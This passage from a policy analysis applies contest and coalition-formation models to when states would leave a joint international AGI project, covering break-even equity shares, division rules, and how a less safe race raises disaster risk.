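That conclusion depends on effort translating directly into results. Kim and colleagues also let contestants choose how risky an approach to take, as research teams do. With convex costs, average effort no longer depends on how the prizes are divided. The contestants also keep part of what they compete for. A state can do a moderate amount of research and bet on a long shot, which takes less effort than outworking its rival. Two equal states with the same cost of x² each have a g of 0.25, compared with 0 when neither can choose its risk. If equal states can choose their risk, an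 all-pay race would be about as attractive to them as a simple lottery.

How prizes affect effort also depends on luck outside the contestants' control. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) found that a single prize draws the most total effort when very large surprises are rare, but that splitting the prize money among several contestants draws more when they are common. If progress toward AGI comes mainly from a few huge, unpredictable breakthroughs, a larger second prize could therefore intensify a race among three or more states.

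## Working out whom the leaver would face and which shares prevent exit

When one of two members leaves a joint project, it races against the other. With three or more members, the leaver may face a remaining bloc, meaning the members that continue together without it, or several separate programs if the project dissolves. The modeler has to decide which of these the leaver expects, and that choice often determines whether the leaver does better by leaving than by staying.

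### What three or four equal players get

Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006), in *When does universal peace prevail?*, asked when a member of a group that shares a prize peacefully would break away and compete for it. Their players are equally strong and compete in a simple lottery contest, with r = 1. The winning group divides the prize V equally. An effort of e costs e²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. If everyone stays in one group, nobody has to spend anything. The 2002 working version gives these payoffs:

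| Players | Each player if all stay | Lone leaver if the rest stay united | Each remaining member | Each player if all split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | V/3 = 0.333V | 3V/8 = 0.375V | 7V/32 = 0.219V | 2V/9 = 0.222V |
| 4 | V/4 = 0.250V | 3V/8 = 0.375V | 11V/72 = 0.153V | 5V/32 = 0.156V |

With three players, leaving raises a player's payoff from 0.333V to 0.375V if the other two stay together and lowers it to 0.222V if they split up. Four players can also form two pairs, which gives each player 0.219V, or one pair against two single players, which gives each member of the pair 0.139V and each single player 0.222V. A player does better than in the full group only if it leaves alone and the others stay in a single bloc.

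The leaver gets 3V/8 however many players it leaves behind. Each member of the bloc would receive only part of the prize but bears the full burden of its own effort, so it leaves some of the work to its partners. In this model, the free-riding exactly cancels the bloc's advantage in numbers. Groups of any size put in the same total effort, so the leaver has an even chance of winning whether the bloc has two members or twenty. It can expect half the prize, less V/8 for its effort. If the bloc breaks up, the leaver faces several rivals that no longer share their winnings, and its chance of winning falls.

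Leaving is profitable because the remaining players stay united as a bloc, so each player would like to be the only one to leave.

Bloch and colleagues also solved a version in which the members of a bloc set their efforts jointly, so they don't free-ride on one another. The leaver then gets 0.29V with three players, which is less than the V/3 it gave up. With four players it gets exactly V/4 and gains nothing by leaving. With five it gets 0.222V, more than its share of V/5, so leaving pays. (The paper counts n + 1 players, so its condition that n be at least 4 means five players or more.)

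### Letting the others choose their reaction

The analysis so far has assumed how the others react when a player leaves. Bloch and colleagues replaced that assumption with a game in which players form groups one after another. One player proposes a group, which forms if all its proposed members accept, and the remaining players then do the same. They proved that once a group smaller than the whole has formed, every remaining player prefers to go alone. A player considering leaving therefore expects a complete breakup and proposes that all stay together. A single group of all players is the only equilibrium outcome, although the proof covers only the version in which group members choose their efforts separately.

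This result depends on a small difference in payoffs. After one of three players has left, the other two get 0.222V each if they separate and 0.219V each if they don't. With four players, the figures are 0.156V and 0.153V. If separating reduced the remaining members' payoffs by even 3%, for instance because they had to divide a data center, they would stay united and the leaver would gain by leaving.

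A bloc that coordinates its effort has more reason to stay together. In this case, the paper's formula gives each of the two remaining members a payoff of 0.23V, which is more than the 0.222V each would get alone. The 2002 version lists the payoff as 0.21V, which would favor separating, but this seems to be a slip.

The shape of the cost function matters too. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, assumes linear costs, meaning every unit of effort costs the same. Two united opponents then free-ride on each other so much that a leaver facing them puts in twice their combined effort and expects a payoff of 4/9 of the prize. If the rest of the group always stays together after a departure, the only stable outcome is for everyone to compete alone. If a departure makes the group collapse, the full group can survive, provided sharing the prize doesn't destroy too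 much of its value.

Sánchez-Pagés also solved the game in which groups form one after another. When sharing destroys little or no value, the first player leaves and the others form a bloc against it, the opposite of what happens with quadratic costs. With three players and a prize that loses nothing when shared, the two who remain get V/9 each whether they stay together or not. Letting the players choose their reaction is more satisfying than assuming it, but the model's prediction can then depend on a tie or on a difference of 2%.

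The comparison of possible reactions below assumes a race among three equal states with r = 1 and linear costs. The winner's prize equals the value of the project, the loser gets nothing, and staying is worth 0.333.

| Reaction of the other two states | Leaver's payoff |
|---|---|
| Stay united, split the prize equally, choose efforts separately | 0.444 |
| Act as one state that is no stronger than the leaver | 0.250 |
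| Act as one state that is twice as efficient as the leaver | 0.111 |
| Split up | 0.111 |

After one state leaves, the remaining members would probably coordinate their budgets, because the project is so important and they already have a common institution for doing so. A model should therefore start by treating them as a single state rather than assuming that they free-ride.

### How decisiveness changes the result

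If the bloc acts as one state and is no stronger than the leaver, the race is a contest between two equals. The leaver's contest value is then g = (2 − r)/4 for any r up to 2. Suppose again that costs are linear, that W = J and L = 0, and that leaving carries no penalty. A member with an equal share of 1/N does better by leaving when

(2 − r)/4 > 1/N, or r < 2 − 4/N

Members with equal shares leave when decisiveness, r, is below 0.67 for three members, 1 for four and 1.2 for five. The limit rises with the number of members because each equal share shrinks, while the value of a race against a single rival, g, stays the same. At r = 2 or more, g is 0, so even a tiny share is enough to keep a member in the project.

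Leaving pays over a smaller range of r when the bloc is stronger. With five members and a bloc twice as efficient as the leaver, leaving is worth 0.293 at r = 0.5 but only 0.111 at r = 1, compared with a share of 0.2 from staying. The table gives the value of r below which leaving pays.

| Members | Bloc as efficient as the leaver | Bloc twice as efficient | Bloc N − 1 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
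| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The last column applies if the members' efficiencies add up. It includes the coordinated version of the model by Bloch and colleagues as a special case, because a lottery with quadratic costs is the same contest as one with linear costs and r = 0.5, and a bloc can avoid the high marginal cost of the last units of effort by spreading its effort over several members. The limit for four members is exactly 0.5, which is why the leaver in their model neither gained nor lost against three coordinated opponents.

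If the members instead expect the project to collapse, an equal member never gains by leaving, whatever the value of r. All N states then have the same chance of winning, so each expects an equal part of the prize, less what it spends on the race.

A loser's prize makes leaving more attractive. If L is a tenth of J, the r needed to keep five equal members from leaving, when the leaver would face an equally strong bloc, rises from 1.2 to about 1.56. If L is a fifth of J, leaving doesn't lower an equal member's expected payoff at any r.

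### Would the bloc hold together?

These limits assume that the bloc survives, which also depends on r. If the project has five equal members and the bloc is no stronger than a single state, the four remaining members expect 0.25 of the prize between them at r = 1, or 0.063 each. If all five states raced separately, each would get 0.040, so the four have good reason to stay together. At r = 0.5, they would get 0.094 each as a bloc and 0.120 apart. A leaver should then expect them to separate, which would leave it with 0.120 instead of the 0.2 it had inside the project.

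After one member leaves, the others do better staying united than breaking up completely only if r is above 0.86 for a project that began with three members, 0.80 for four and 0.77 for five. In a three-member project, a member gains from leaving only if r is below 0.67, so no value of r makes leaving profitable while keeping the other two together. Both conditions hold for r between 0.80 and 1 with four members, and between 0.77 and 1.2 with five. Larger projects of equals are therefore more exposed to exit than small ones, but over a narrower range of r than the simple rule implies.

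Members of the remaining bloc can also gain by leaving. In the five-member case at r = 1, one of the four remaining members would get 0.063 by staying in the bloc, but 0.111 in a three-way race if it left and the other three stayed united. It would stay only if it expected its departure to cause a general breakup.

Which member leaves may matter as much as how many remain. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, studied three players with fixed strengths. Two of them ally against the third only if the contest success function has increasing returns, meaning that their combined strength counts for more than their separate strengths added together. Any alliance tends to unite the weaker players against the strongest. The remaining members should therefore be more likely to stay together if the leaver is dominant than if it is small. But in the AGI case,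 a dominant leaver would also take the best laboratories with it, and the others might be weak even if they stayed united.

### Break-even shares

Once the modeler has settled on a rival and a value of g, the exit inequality gives each member's break-even share:

Break-even share = (L + (W − L)g − d) / J

As before, d is the cost of leaving. When W = J and both L and d are 0, the break-even share is g.

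Suppose a project has two members and one is four times as efficient as the other, so ρ = 0.25. The next table uses the contest values from the earlier solutions.

| r | Stronger member needs | Weaker member needs | Shares for the stronger member that keep both in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 56% to 78% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 64% to 96% |
| 2 or more | 0.75 | 0 | 75% to 100% |

Many unequal splits would prevent exit, but an equal split doesn't in any row. At r = 1, the two break-even shares add up to 0.68, and the other 0.32 is what the two states would have spent on the race. They can divide this saving however they like. Dividing it equally gives the stronger member a total share of 80% and the weaker one 20%.

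With three members, a division can give too little to a strong member or to a weak one. Suppose one member has an efficiency of 4, the other two have 1 each, and a bloc's efficiency is the sum of its members'. At r = 0.5, the strong member needs a share of at least 46% to stay, and each weak member needs 20%. The strong member would leave under an equal split. A weak member would leave if shares were proportional to efficiency (67%, 17% and 17%), because luck gives it a better chance of winning than its efficiency suggests. A split of 55%, 22.5% and 22.5% keeps all three. At r = 1, the strong member needs 44% and each weak member only 3%, so proportional shares keep all three, but the strong member would still leave under an equal split.

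The same calculation gives a rough idea of when Forethought's proposed shares would prevent exit. In the earlier example, the American share of the equity gave an s of about 0.49. At r = 1, with W = J, L = 0 and no cost of leaving, the United States would stay unless its chance of beating everyone else combined were above 70%. An average smaller founder, with about 2%, would stay unless its chance against a bloc that included the United States were above 14%, and few smaller founders would have that good a chance.

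The loser's prize is a bigger problem for these small shares. A founder that expected to get more than 2% of the project's value as an outsider would do better to leave, whatever its odds of winning a race. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country outside the project that trains no frontier models gets cheap but restricted access to the project's systems, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. It also gets a little of the 10% of equity reserved for such countries, half of which is divided equally among them and half by population. These benefits discourage outsiders from racing, but they also reduce the advantage of membership. A small founder may stay mainly for its say in how the project is run, so a modeler should include the value of that say in s.

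### When no division works

Reallocating shares can prevent exit only if the members' break-even shares add up to no more than 1. This condition always holds in a race between two states whose prizes together equal J, because the race uses up some of the prize. With three or more members, the sum can exceed 1. For example, three equal members that each expect the other two to stay united as a single, equally strong rival need 0.375 each at r = 0.5, or 1.125 in total. Any member that gets less than 0.375 leaves, so at least one will leave however the shares are divided.

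Each member expects that it would be the only one to leave, and they can't all be right. But each can hold that expectation sincerely, and negotiators who treat the demands as bluffing or greed would be looking for a compromise that doesn't exist.

The result depends on how strong the remaining bloc is. If the bloc's efficiency is the sum of its members' efficiencies and r = 1, a member's break-even share is the square of its fraction of the project's total efficiency. These squares never total more than 1, so some division always prevents exit. Each of five equal members, for example, would need only 0.04. At r = 0.5, each would need 0.222, or 1.11 in total, so no division could keep all five in.

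A penalty for leaving can keep members in the project when their shares alone would not. For the three members that need 0.375 each, a penalty of about 0.042 of the project's value makes equal shares just sufficient. The penalty must be large enough to deter the member that gains most by leaving. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) works through an example with four countries, only two of which form an agreement when there is no penalty. A penalty of 0.143, in that model's units, stops some departures, but stopping them all takes 1.424, because one country gains that much by leaving the full agreement. A uniform penalty high enough to deter the most tempted member is far higher than most of the others need, so giving that member a larger share may be the better solution when the total allows it.

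The members could also agree to dissolve the project if anyone leaves. Equal members who believed this would happen would all stay. But in the example with five members at r = 1, the four who remained would each get 0.063 by continuing the project and 0.040 by dissolving it, so the leaver might well doubt that they would keep the agreement.

Exit is easier to prevent when several members can enjoy the project's benefits at once. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), a survey with some new results, allows the value of the prize to each member to fall more slowly than the group grows. With linear costs and free-riding blocs, three members will stay together if each gets at least 41% of what a sole owner would get. This holds even if each expects the other two to remain united after it leaves. For five members, the threshold is about 45%. These percentages are not Bloch's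 own, and they assume that the prize loses value in the same regular way in groups of every size. Medical discoveries would easily meet the threshold, but a fixed stock of profits split among three members would not, since each would get only 33%.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) gives a more optimistic result for agreements that are binding while they last. The signatories of each new agreement divide the surplus it creates over what they would have had without it, so every member gets its fallback plus something extra, much like the 80–20 split above. Heitzig proves that an agreement among all players then lasts once they reach it, even if a single member has the right to end it. Ending it would return everyone to the previous arrangement, which that member had already judged to be worse.

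Reaching the agreement is harder, because a player may prefer a smaller arrangement in which its position is better. Heitzig proves that the players reach it if there are three of them, if they care little about the future, or if the amount in dispute is smaller than each one's share of the gain from full cooperation. Patient players are the difficult case because they lose little by waiting for a better division. The model contains no contest and allows side payments of any size, so it applies best to a project whose richer members can pay the others.

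### Whether members will honor the shares

All of these calculations take s as given, but a state also has to consider what its share will be worth once AGI exists and its partners no longer need that state.

The members may fight over the prize they have won together. If N equal members hold a second lottery contest among themselves, each ends up with 1/N² of the prize, so each of three members gets a ninth instead of a third. If a binding rule protects half the prize and they fight over the rest, each of the three gets 2/9. A member that expects a fight should use these lower figures for s. At r = 1, leaving is worth 0.25 to an equal member that expects to face a single equally strong bloc, so the promise of a third is enough to keep it in the project, but 2/9 is not.

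The remaining bloc's members may also doubt that their partners will share the winnings. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, Konishi and Pan (2021) describe an earlier result by Esteban and Sákovics for three players competing for a prize that only one can finally hold. No alliance forms if the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. Konishi and Pan find that alliances can form when the efforts are moderately complementary, meaning that each ally's contribution makes the other's more useful. One state's chips and another's researchers might fit that description. Two members with similar laboratories would have less reason to trust each other to stay.

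### Preparing to leave in order to bargain

Members may also try to renegotiate before the project succeeds, and for that they need a believable alternative. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas 2019) models two sides that first invest in capacity, then either bargain over the prize or spend more to fight for it. If they bargain, they divide the gain from avoiding a fight equally. Each side still invests in capacity that it never uses, because a stronger threat brings it a larger share of the prize.

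Investing in capacity can substantially reduce what each side gains from a settlement. Suppose the two sides are equal and a side's effort in a fight is its variable spending multiplied by the square root of its capacity. Each side then invests 12.5% of the prize in capacity. They settle on half the prize each, which leaves each side with 0.375 of the prize after subtracting its investment. A government in such a project should therefore put 0.375 into the exit inequality instead of 0.5.

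Now suppose one side's costs are half its rival's, for capacity and for fighting alike. In a fight it would win 89% of the time, while bargaining would give it 74% of the prize. After subtracting all costs, it expects 0.70 from fighting and 0.64 from bargaining, so it prefers to fight. The weaker side would get 0.16 from bargaining and almost nothing from fighting. (Both examples apply Schaller and Skaperdas's formulas to invented costs.)

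The stronger side does badly in bargaining partly because the threat of a fight makes the weaker side invest heavily, whereas a much weaker side invests little when a fight is certain. Schaller and Skaperdas also consider bargaining in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker side makes the offer, the stronger side almost always prefers to fight.

Both sides would gain from fixing the shares before either invests. In the example, a binding 75–25 split gives the stronger side more than its 0.70 and the weaker one more than its 0.16. A joint AGI project therefore has to settle its shares early and limit what members build on their own, or members will still be able to press for different shares.

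Under Forethought's proposal, members would agree to train no frontier models outside the project, which limits their solo capacity. But Forethought also lists ways for other countries to put pressure on the United States before the project exists. They could start a rival program, or buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. Forethought suggests that these threats might not need to be particularly credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, a threat works only to the extent that a side has spent resources on it.

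The equipment's location matters for the same reason. The proposal places half of the project's data centers in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. A state that could seize the machines on its territory would start a race with a large part of the joint investment. The project's kill switches would lower that state's g.

### What a binding division rule can do

Boudreau and Sanders argue in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements* that how allies divide a prize determines how well they compete for it. In their basic case, two of three equal players ally and agree in advance to split the prize equally. Both free-ride, and the alliance wins only one time in three. The outsider's expected payoff is 4/9 of the prize, while the allies' combined payoff is 2/9, no more than if they had competed separately.

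They then consider a rule that divides the prize in proportion to what each ally contributed. An ally that does more now receives more, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. The two allies compete as hard as if they were on their own, and the outsider's payoff falls from 4/9 to 1/9. If working together also cuts the allies' costs by a quarter, each ally gets 0.16 and the outsider only 0.04. (These payoffs are not Boudreau and Sanders's own.)

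In a joint project of three equal members, a member that expects the other two to split their winnings equally should leave, because it would get 4/9 by leaving and only a third by staying. If the other two are bound to divide by contribution, it should stay. Dividing by contribution doesn't leave those two worse off, even without any savings, since each gets 1/9 under either division. The members could therefore write into their treaty that shares are fixed as long as everyone stays and depend on contributions once somebody leaves to race.

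Contribution-based shares would be a poor choice for the undivided project if members could raise their shares by outspending one another. With no outside rival to beat, the extra spending would be wasted. Bloch's survey describes a similar waste between two groups of equal size. Each group does better by rewarding its members for effort, whatever the other group does, but both would be better off if neither did.

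Boudreau and Sanders cite NATO as evidence. Between 1967 and 1990, when the alliance relied more on conventional forces, studies found that each ally's spending roughly matched its benefits, with no sign of free-riding by smaller members. In the 2000s, spending no longer matched benefits, and free-riding returned. The pattern fits the theory, but the threats NATO faced and the weapons it needed changed at the same time, and its members were sharing protection rather than dividing a prize.

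A division rule also needs a means of enforcement. Boudreau and Sanders suggest an international organization, an outside superpower allied with both parties, or the parties' own interest in preserving the alliance. None of these fits a joint AGI project well. The superpower would itself be a member with a stake in the outcome, and an organization could do little against a state that already controlled AGI. The value of future cooperation is also lowest just after the project succeeds, when one member may be able to do without the rest.

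Technical controls may be a better substitute. Under Forethought's plan, if engineers can make such a scheme work, nobody could decrypt the model weights without the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine. No single leaver, including the United States, could then take the finished system by itself. The promised shares might not last, however, because the draft treaty is an interim arrangement. It calls for a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A member that expected to be weak by then should expect to keep its promised share only until the new negotiations, and to get something closer to its break-even share afterwards.

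## Allowing for a race that is run less safely

The solo payoff, L + (W − L)g, treats AGI as certain to work as intended. A disaster, such as losing control of the system, could wipe out both prizes. If one member's exit starts a race in which states take fewer precautions, a disaster becomes more likely, and the formula overstates the value of leaving. The size of this error depends on decisiveness and the prize spread, which are both already in the model.

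### Trading safety for speed

Much of the work on this problem starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is worth 0 to every team.

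Teams cut safety because a small cut may take them past a rival. This is less tempting when µ is high, since gaps in capability are then usually too wide to close by cutting corners. More teams generally make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.9, a µ of 1.44 and no team knowing anyone's capability, the model's formulas give a 20% chance of disaster for two teams and 68% for five. (Armstrong and colleagues found an exception: extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and µ is high.)

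A joint project that breaks up completely may therefore be more dangerous than one that loses a single member. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this structure but no longer assume that the best performer always wins. Two states each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, and a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The logistic formula turns the gap in performance into a chance of winning, with a decisiveness of m. If p is a state's chance of winning and η the enmity,

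Expected payoff = p × own safety + (1 − p) × (1 − η) × rival's safety

Enmity is what a state loses when its rival succeeds safely instead of the state itself. It corresponds to the prize spread, measured against the gap between winning and disaster:

η = (W − L) / (W + D)

D is how far below its starting point a disaster would leave the state. With prizes of 100 and 20, η is 0.8 if D is 0 and 0.4 if D is 100.

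The parameter m measures how much a state gains by cutting safety, so it is not interchangeable with r. Suppose two equal states are both fully safe and m is 5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. With η at 0.9, its expected payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.60, so each state has a reason to cut its safety.

To find where the cutting stops, suppose both states are at safety level z and one cuts a little more, by ε. It wins half the time, so the added danger costs it ε/2. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηz. The two effects balance when

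z = 2/(ηm)

If the formula gives a safety level above 1, both states stay fully safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues use an η of 0.9 in several simulations, with m at 5 for moderate decisiveness and 10 for high decisiveness. For equal states that know they are equal, the formula gives a safety level of 0.44 when m is 5, which means a 56% chance of disaster. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.24, less than half of what each would get if both stayed fully safe. When m is 10, the chance of disaster is 78%. The formula and percentages follow from the paper's payoffs but do not appear in it.

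Only the product of η and m matters here, so halving the spread reduces the danger as much as halving decisiveness. The spending rule for a Tullock contest has the same form, with equal states each spending r(W − L)/4. A state gives up safety in this model, and money in the Tullock contest, to improve its chance of winning.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. The contest's pressure on each company is proportional to the same product, decisiveness multiplied by the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in the basic race at 75%, a figure from a published scenario rather than an estimate. Halving decisiveness lowers that chance to 49%. Doubling decisiveness raises it only to 81%, because the companies run out of computing power to move into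 research. A common rule on speed that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lower it to 6%.

### What the rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. When neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level. Each is reluctant to cut safety because it can't tell whether the race is close enough for the cut to matter. This is always at least as safe as when each state knows only its own capability. With µ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, their formula gives a 1% chance of disaster at m = 5 and 11% at m = 10.

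When each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, stronger states are more careful. They will probably win anyway, so they gain little by neglecting safety and would often suffer the consequences. The danger comes from weak states that win. In a very decisive race, where capability almost entirely determines the winner, this requires both states to be weak.

When both states' capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. Close rivals cut safety heavily, while a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to try. As the race becomes less decisive, close rivals quickly become more careful because a small edge no longer secures the win. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge in a race with a lot of luck and more dangerous in a decisive one. For the same µ and η, the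 switch happens at an m of about 6.

In the first two cases, more decisiveness always increases the danger, unless there is no danger. With public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a race without luck is more dangerous than one that is all luck. In their simulations, the danger rises steeply with m and then falls slightly once m is above 20. The table shows why, using their payoffs with η at 0.9. The lead in the table is the gap in capability, measured in the same units as safety.

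| Leader's advantage | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 68% | 73% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 45% | 45% | 33% |

The follower takes fewer precautions than the leader, so the outcome is especially dangerous if the follower wins by luck. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of this falls from 28% at m = 10 to 17% at m = 20. Without luck, the chance is zero, and the leader needs to cut its own safety only far enough that the follower gains nothing by undercutting it.

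States that have just left a joint project would probably start near the top row. They have seen each other's models and worked with each other's researchers, so they know roughly how capable their rivals are, and shared research will have narrowed the gaps between them. If the race is decisive, this is the most dangerous starting position. A member that supplied most of the project's chips and talent might start with a large lead.

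Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed. The United States later carried out the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This is weak evidence for the model, because the United States had also entered the war, which raised enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

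### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far, only the winner's safety level has mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states run dangerous tests, so overall safety is a weighted average of the two levels. The winner's level has weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases.

Part of the reason is that safety becomes a public good. A state still falls behind by taking precautions, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins. For two equal states, this multiplies the safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). With equal weights, η at 0.9 and m at 5, the safety level falls from 0.44 to 0.24, and the chance of disaster rises from 56% to 76%. When capabilities differ, the risk also rises because the loser's carelessness now counts too, and the loser is usually the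 weaker and less careful state.

This version probably describes exit better, because the remaining bloc would keep testing its systems whether or not the leaver was ahead, and the loser might well finish its own AGI later.

### The disaster correction

To correct the exit inequality, let q₀ be the probability of disaster if the member stays and q₁ the probability if it leaves. J, W and L now describe outcomes without a disaster, and E is the solo payoff, L + (W − L)g. Leaving pays if

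(1 − q₁)E − q₁D > (1 − q₀)sJ − q₀D

Multiplying all of E by the chance of avoiding disaster also accounts for lower spending, since states spend less on a prize that may never exist. Gan similarly multiplies each laboratory's whole stake by the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. The formula assumes that the danger doesn't depend on who wins or how much each state spends.

Rearranging the inequality separates the extra risk from the rest:

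(1 − q₀)(E − sJ) > (q₁ − q₀)(E + D)

The left side is the gain from leaving if there is no disaster, multiplied by the chance that the joint project avoids one. The right side is the extra risk from leaving, multiplied by what the state would lose in a disaster. If leaving adds no risk, the right side is zero and the original inequality still gives the correct decision, however dangerous AGI is.

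In the earlier example, a member is four times as efficient as its only partner, r = 1, the prizes are 100 and 20, and the member gets half of a project worth 100 if it stays. Leaving is worth about 71 to the member and staying is worth 50. Here we also assume that a disaster would leave the member 100 below its starting point.

| Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
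|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 | 71 |
| 10% | 10% | 35 | 54 |
| 30% | 30% | 5 | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 35 | 20 |

This member does better by leaving in every row except the last, where leaving raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 30%. Starting from a 10% risk, an increase of about 11 percentage points is enough to keep it in the project. If a disaster only returned the member to its starting point, the increase would have to be 27 points. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000, less than 2 points would be enough.

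A modeler should therefore compare the risk if a member leaves with the risk if it stays. If a project leaves out a major AI power, its members may already be in a dangerous race with that outsider. Suppose the risk is 25% with the project intact and 30% after a member leaves. In this example, the extra 5 percentage points are not enough to stop the member from leaving, even though 30% is a very high risk.

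The correction also strengthens the earlier warning about windfall clauses. A larger loser's prize raises the solo payoff and makes the race safer by narrowing the spread. Consider two equal states with W and D at 100, r at 1, m at 10 and no risk inside the joint project. With a loser's prize of 20, η is 0.4, the race has a 50% chance of disaster, and leaving is worth −30. With a loser's prize of 60, η is 0.2, both states stay fully safe, and leaving is worth 70, more than half of the project. This rough calculation treats the choices of budget and safety as separate. Sanctions that hurt only a losing leaver deter exit, but they make the race more dangerous for everyone if a member leaves anyway.

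### Fear of disaster before and after exit

A government might expect to leave the project and then slow down if its own program became too dangerous. Tan's model of two states deciding when to deploy AGI gives a reason to doubt that it would slow down. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and nothing for the follower, a state rushes to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster would cost each state 200, that state expects a loss unless AGI is worth at least 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values, where a state rushes despite expecting a loss, the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster widens this range, because the state then needs AGI to be worth 112.5 to break even but still rushes once it is worth more than 12.5.

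The size of the disaster cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now, and both carry the same risk. This is the case q₁ = q₀ in the disaster correction. A UChicago Harris article (2026) about the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describes the same logic among companies, which may keep racing for an AGI with negative expected value because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway.

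Leaving a joint project is a different decision because staying can be safer. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe grows with the time spent on safety research. If unsolved safety problems shrink at a rate of 20% a year, the chance of safety is 86% after ten years and 63% after five. A race that halved a ten-year schedule would therefore add 23 percentage points of risk, more than enough to keep the member in the table from leaving. The risk of disaster can stop a government from leaving even if that risk would no longer slow it down near the end of a race.

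In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a worse disaster also makes states more careful during the race. With prizes of 100 and 20 and m at 5, raising D from 0 to 100 lowers the danger in a race between equals from 50% to zero. Each state in this model controls the safety of its own system, whereas in Tan's basic model both states have the same chance of a safe AGI at any given time. Which assumption is better depends on whether a state close to finishing can still make its own system much safer without losing the race.

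Whether a state pauses also depends on what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. A state pauses only if a catastrophe would be bad enough relative to a safe win. The threshold of 1.6 given earlier applies when an equal rival also pauses. If the rival races, their formula gives a threshold of 8.9. Doubling the luck parameter lowers that to 2.2, so a less decisive race also makes it easier for one state to be careful alone.

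Root adds the possibility of preemptive strikes, which makes the rivalry between the United States and China less stable. If a rival might attack the leaver's data centers before the leaver finishes building AGI, q₁ should include the risk of war. Root also finds that cumulative dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation. A 2% annual risk compounds to about 18% over a decade.

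The correction can also favor exit. In an extension of Tan's model, a state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an additional reason to deploy first, equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in their chances of a safe AGI. A member of a joint project may likewise consider itself more careful than its partners. Suppose a member with half the project would get 40 by leaving and 50 by staying if there were no danger. If it puts the risk of disaster at 30% inside the project and 20% in a race that it might win, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, leaving is worth 12 and staying only 5. Warnings about the severity of a disaster would make this member more eager to leave, unless its partners can convince it that the joint project is at least as safe as a race.

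## Picking parameter values for an AGI race

Nobody has measured decisiveness, r, for a race to AGI, but data on today's AI competition can narrow the ranges for r, the cost ratio ρ and the prize spread. Officials' statements about the race are also evidence because, as Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

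### Computing power and relative strength

Computing power is the best-measured part of effort. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, says the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. Dan Wang puts the American advantage over China at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

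Funding is harder to compare. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, but that figure excludes government spending.

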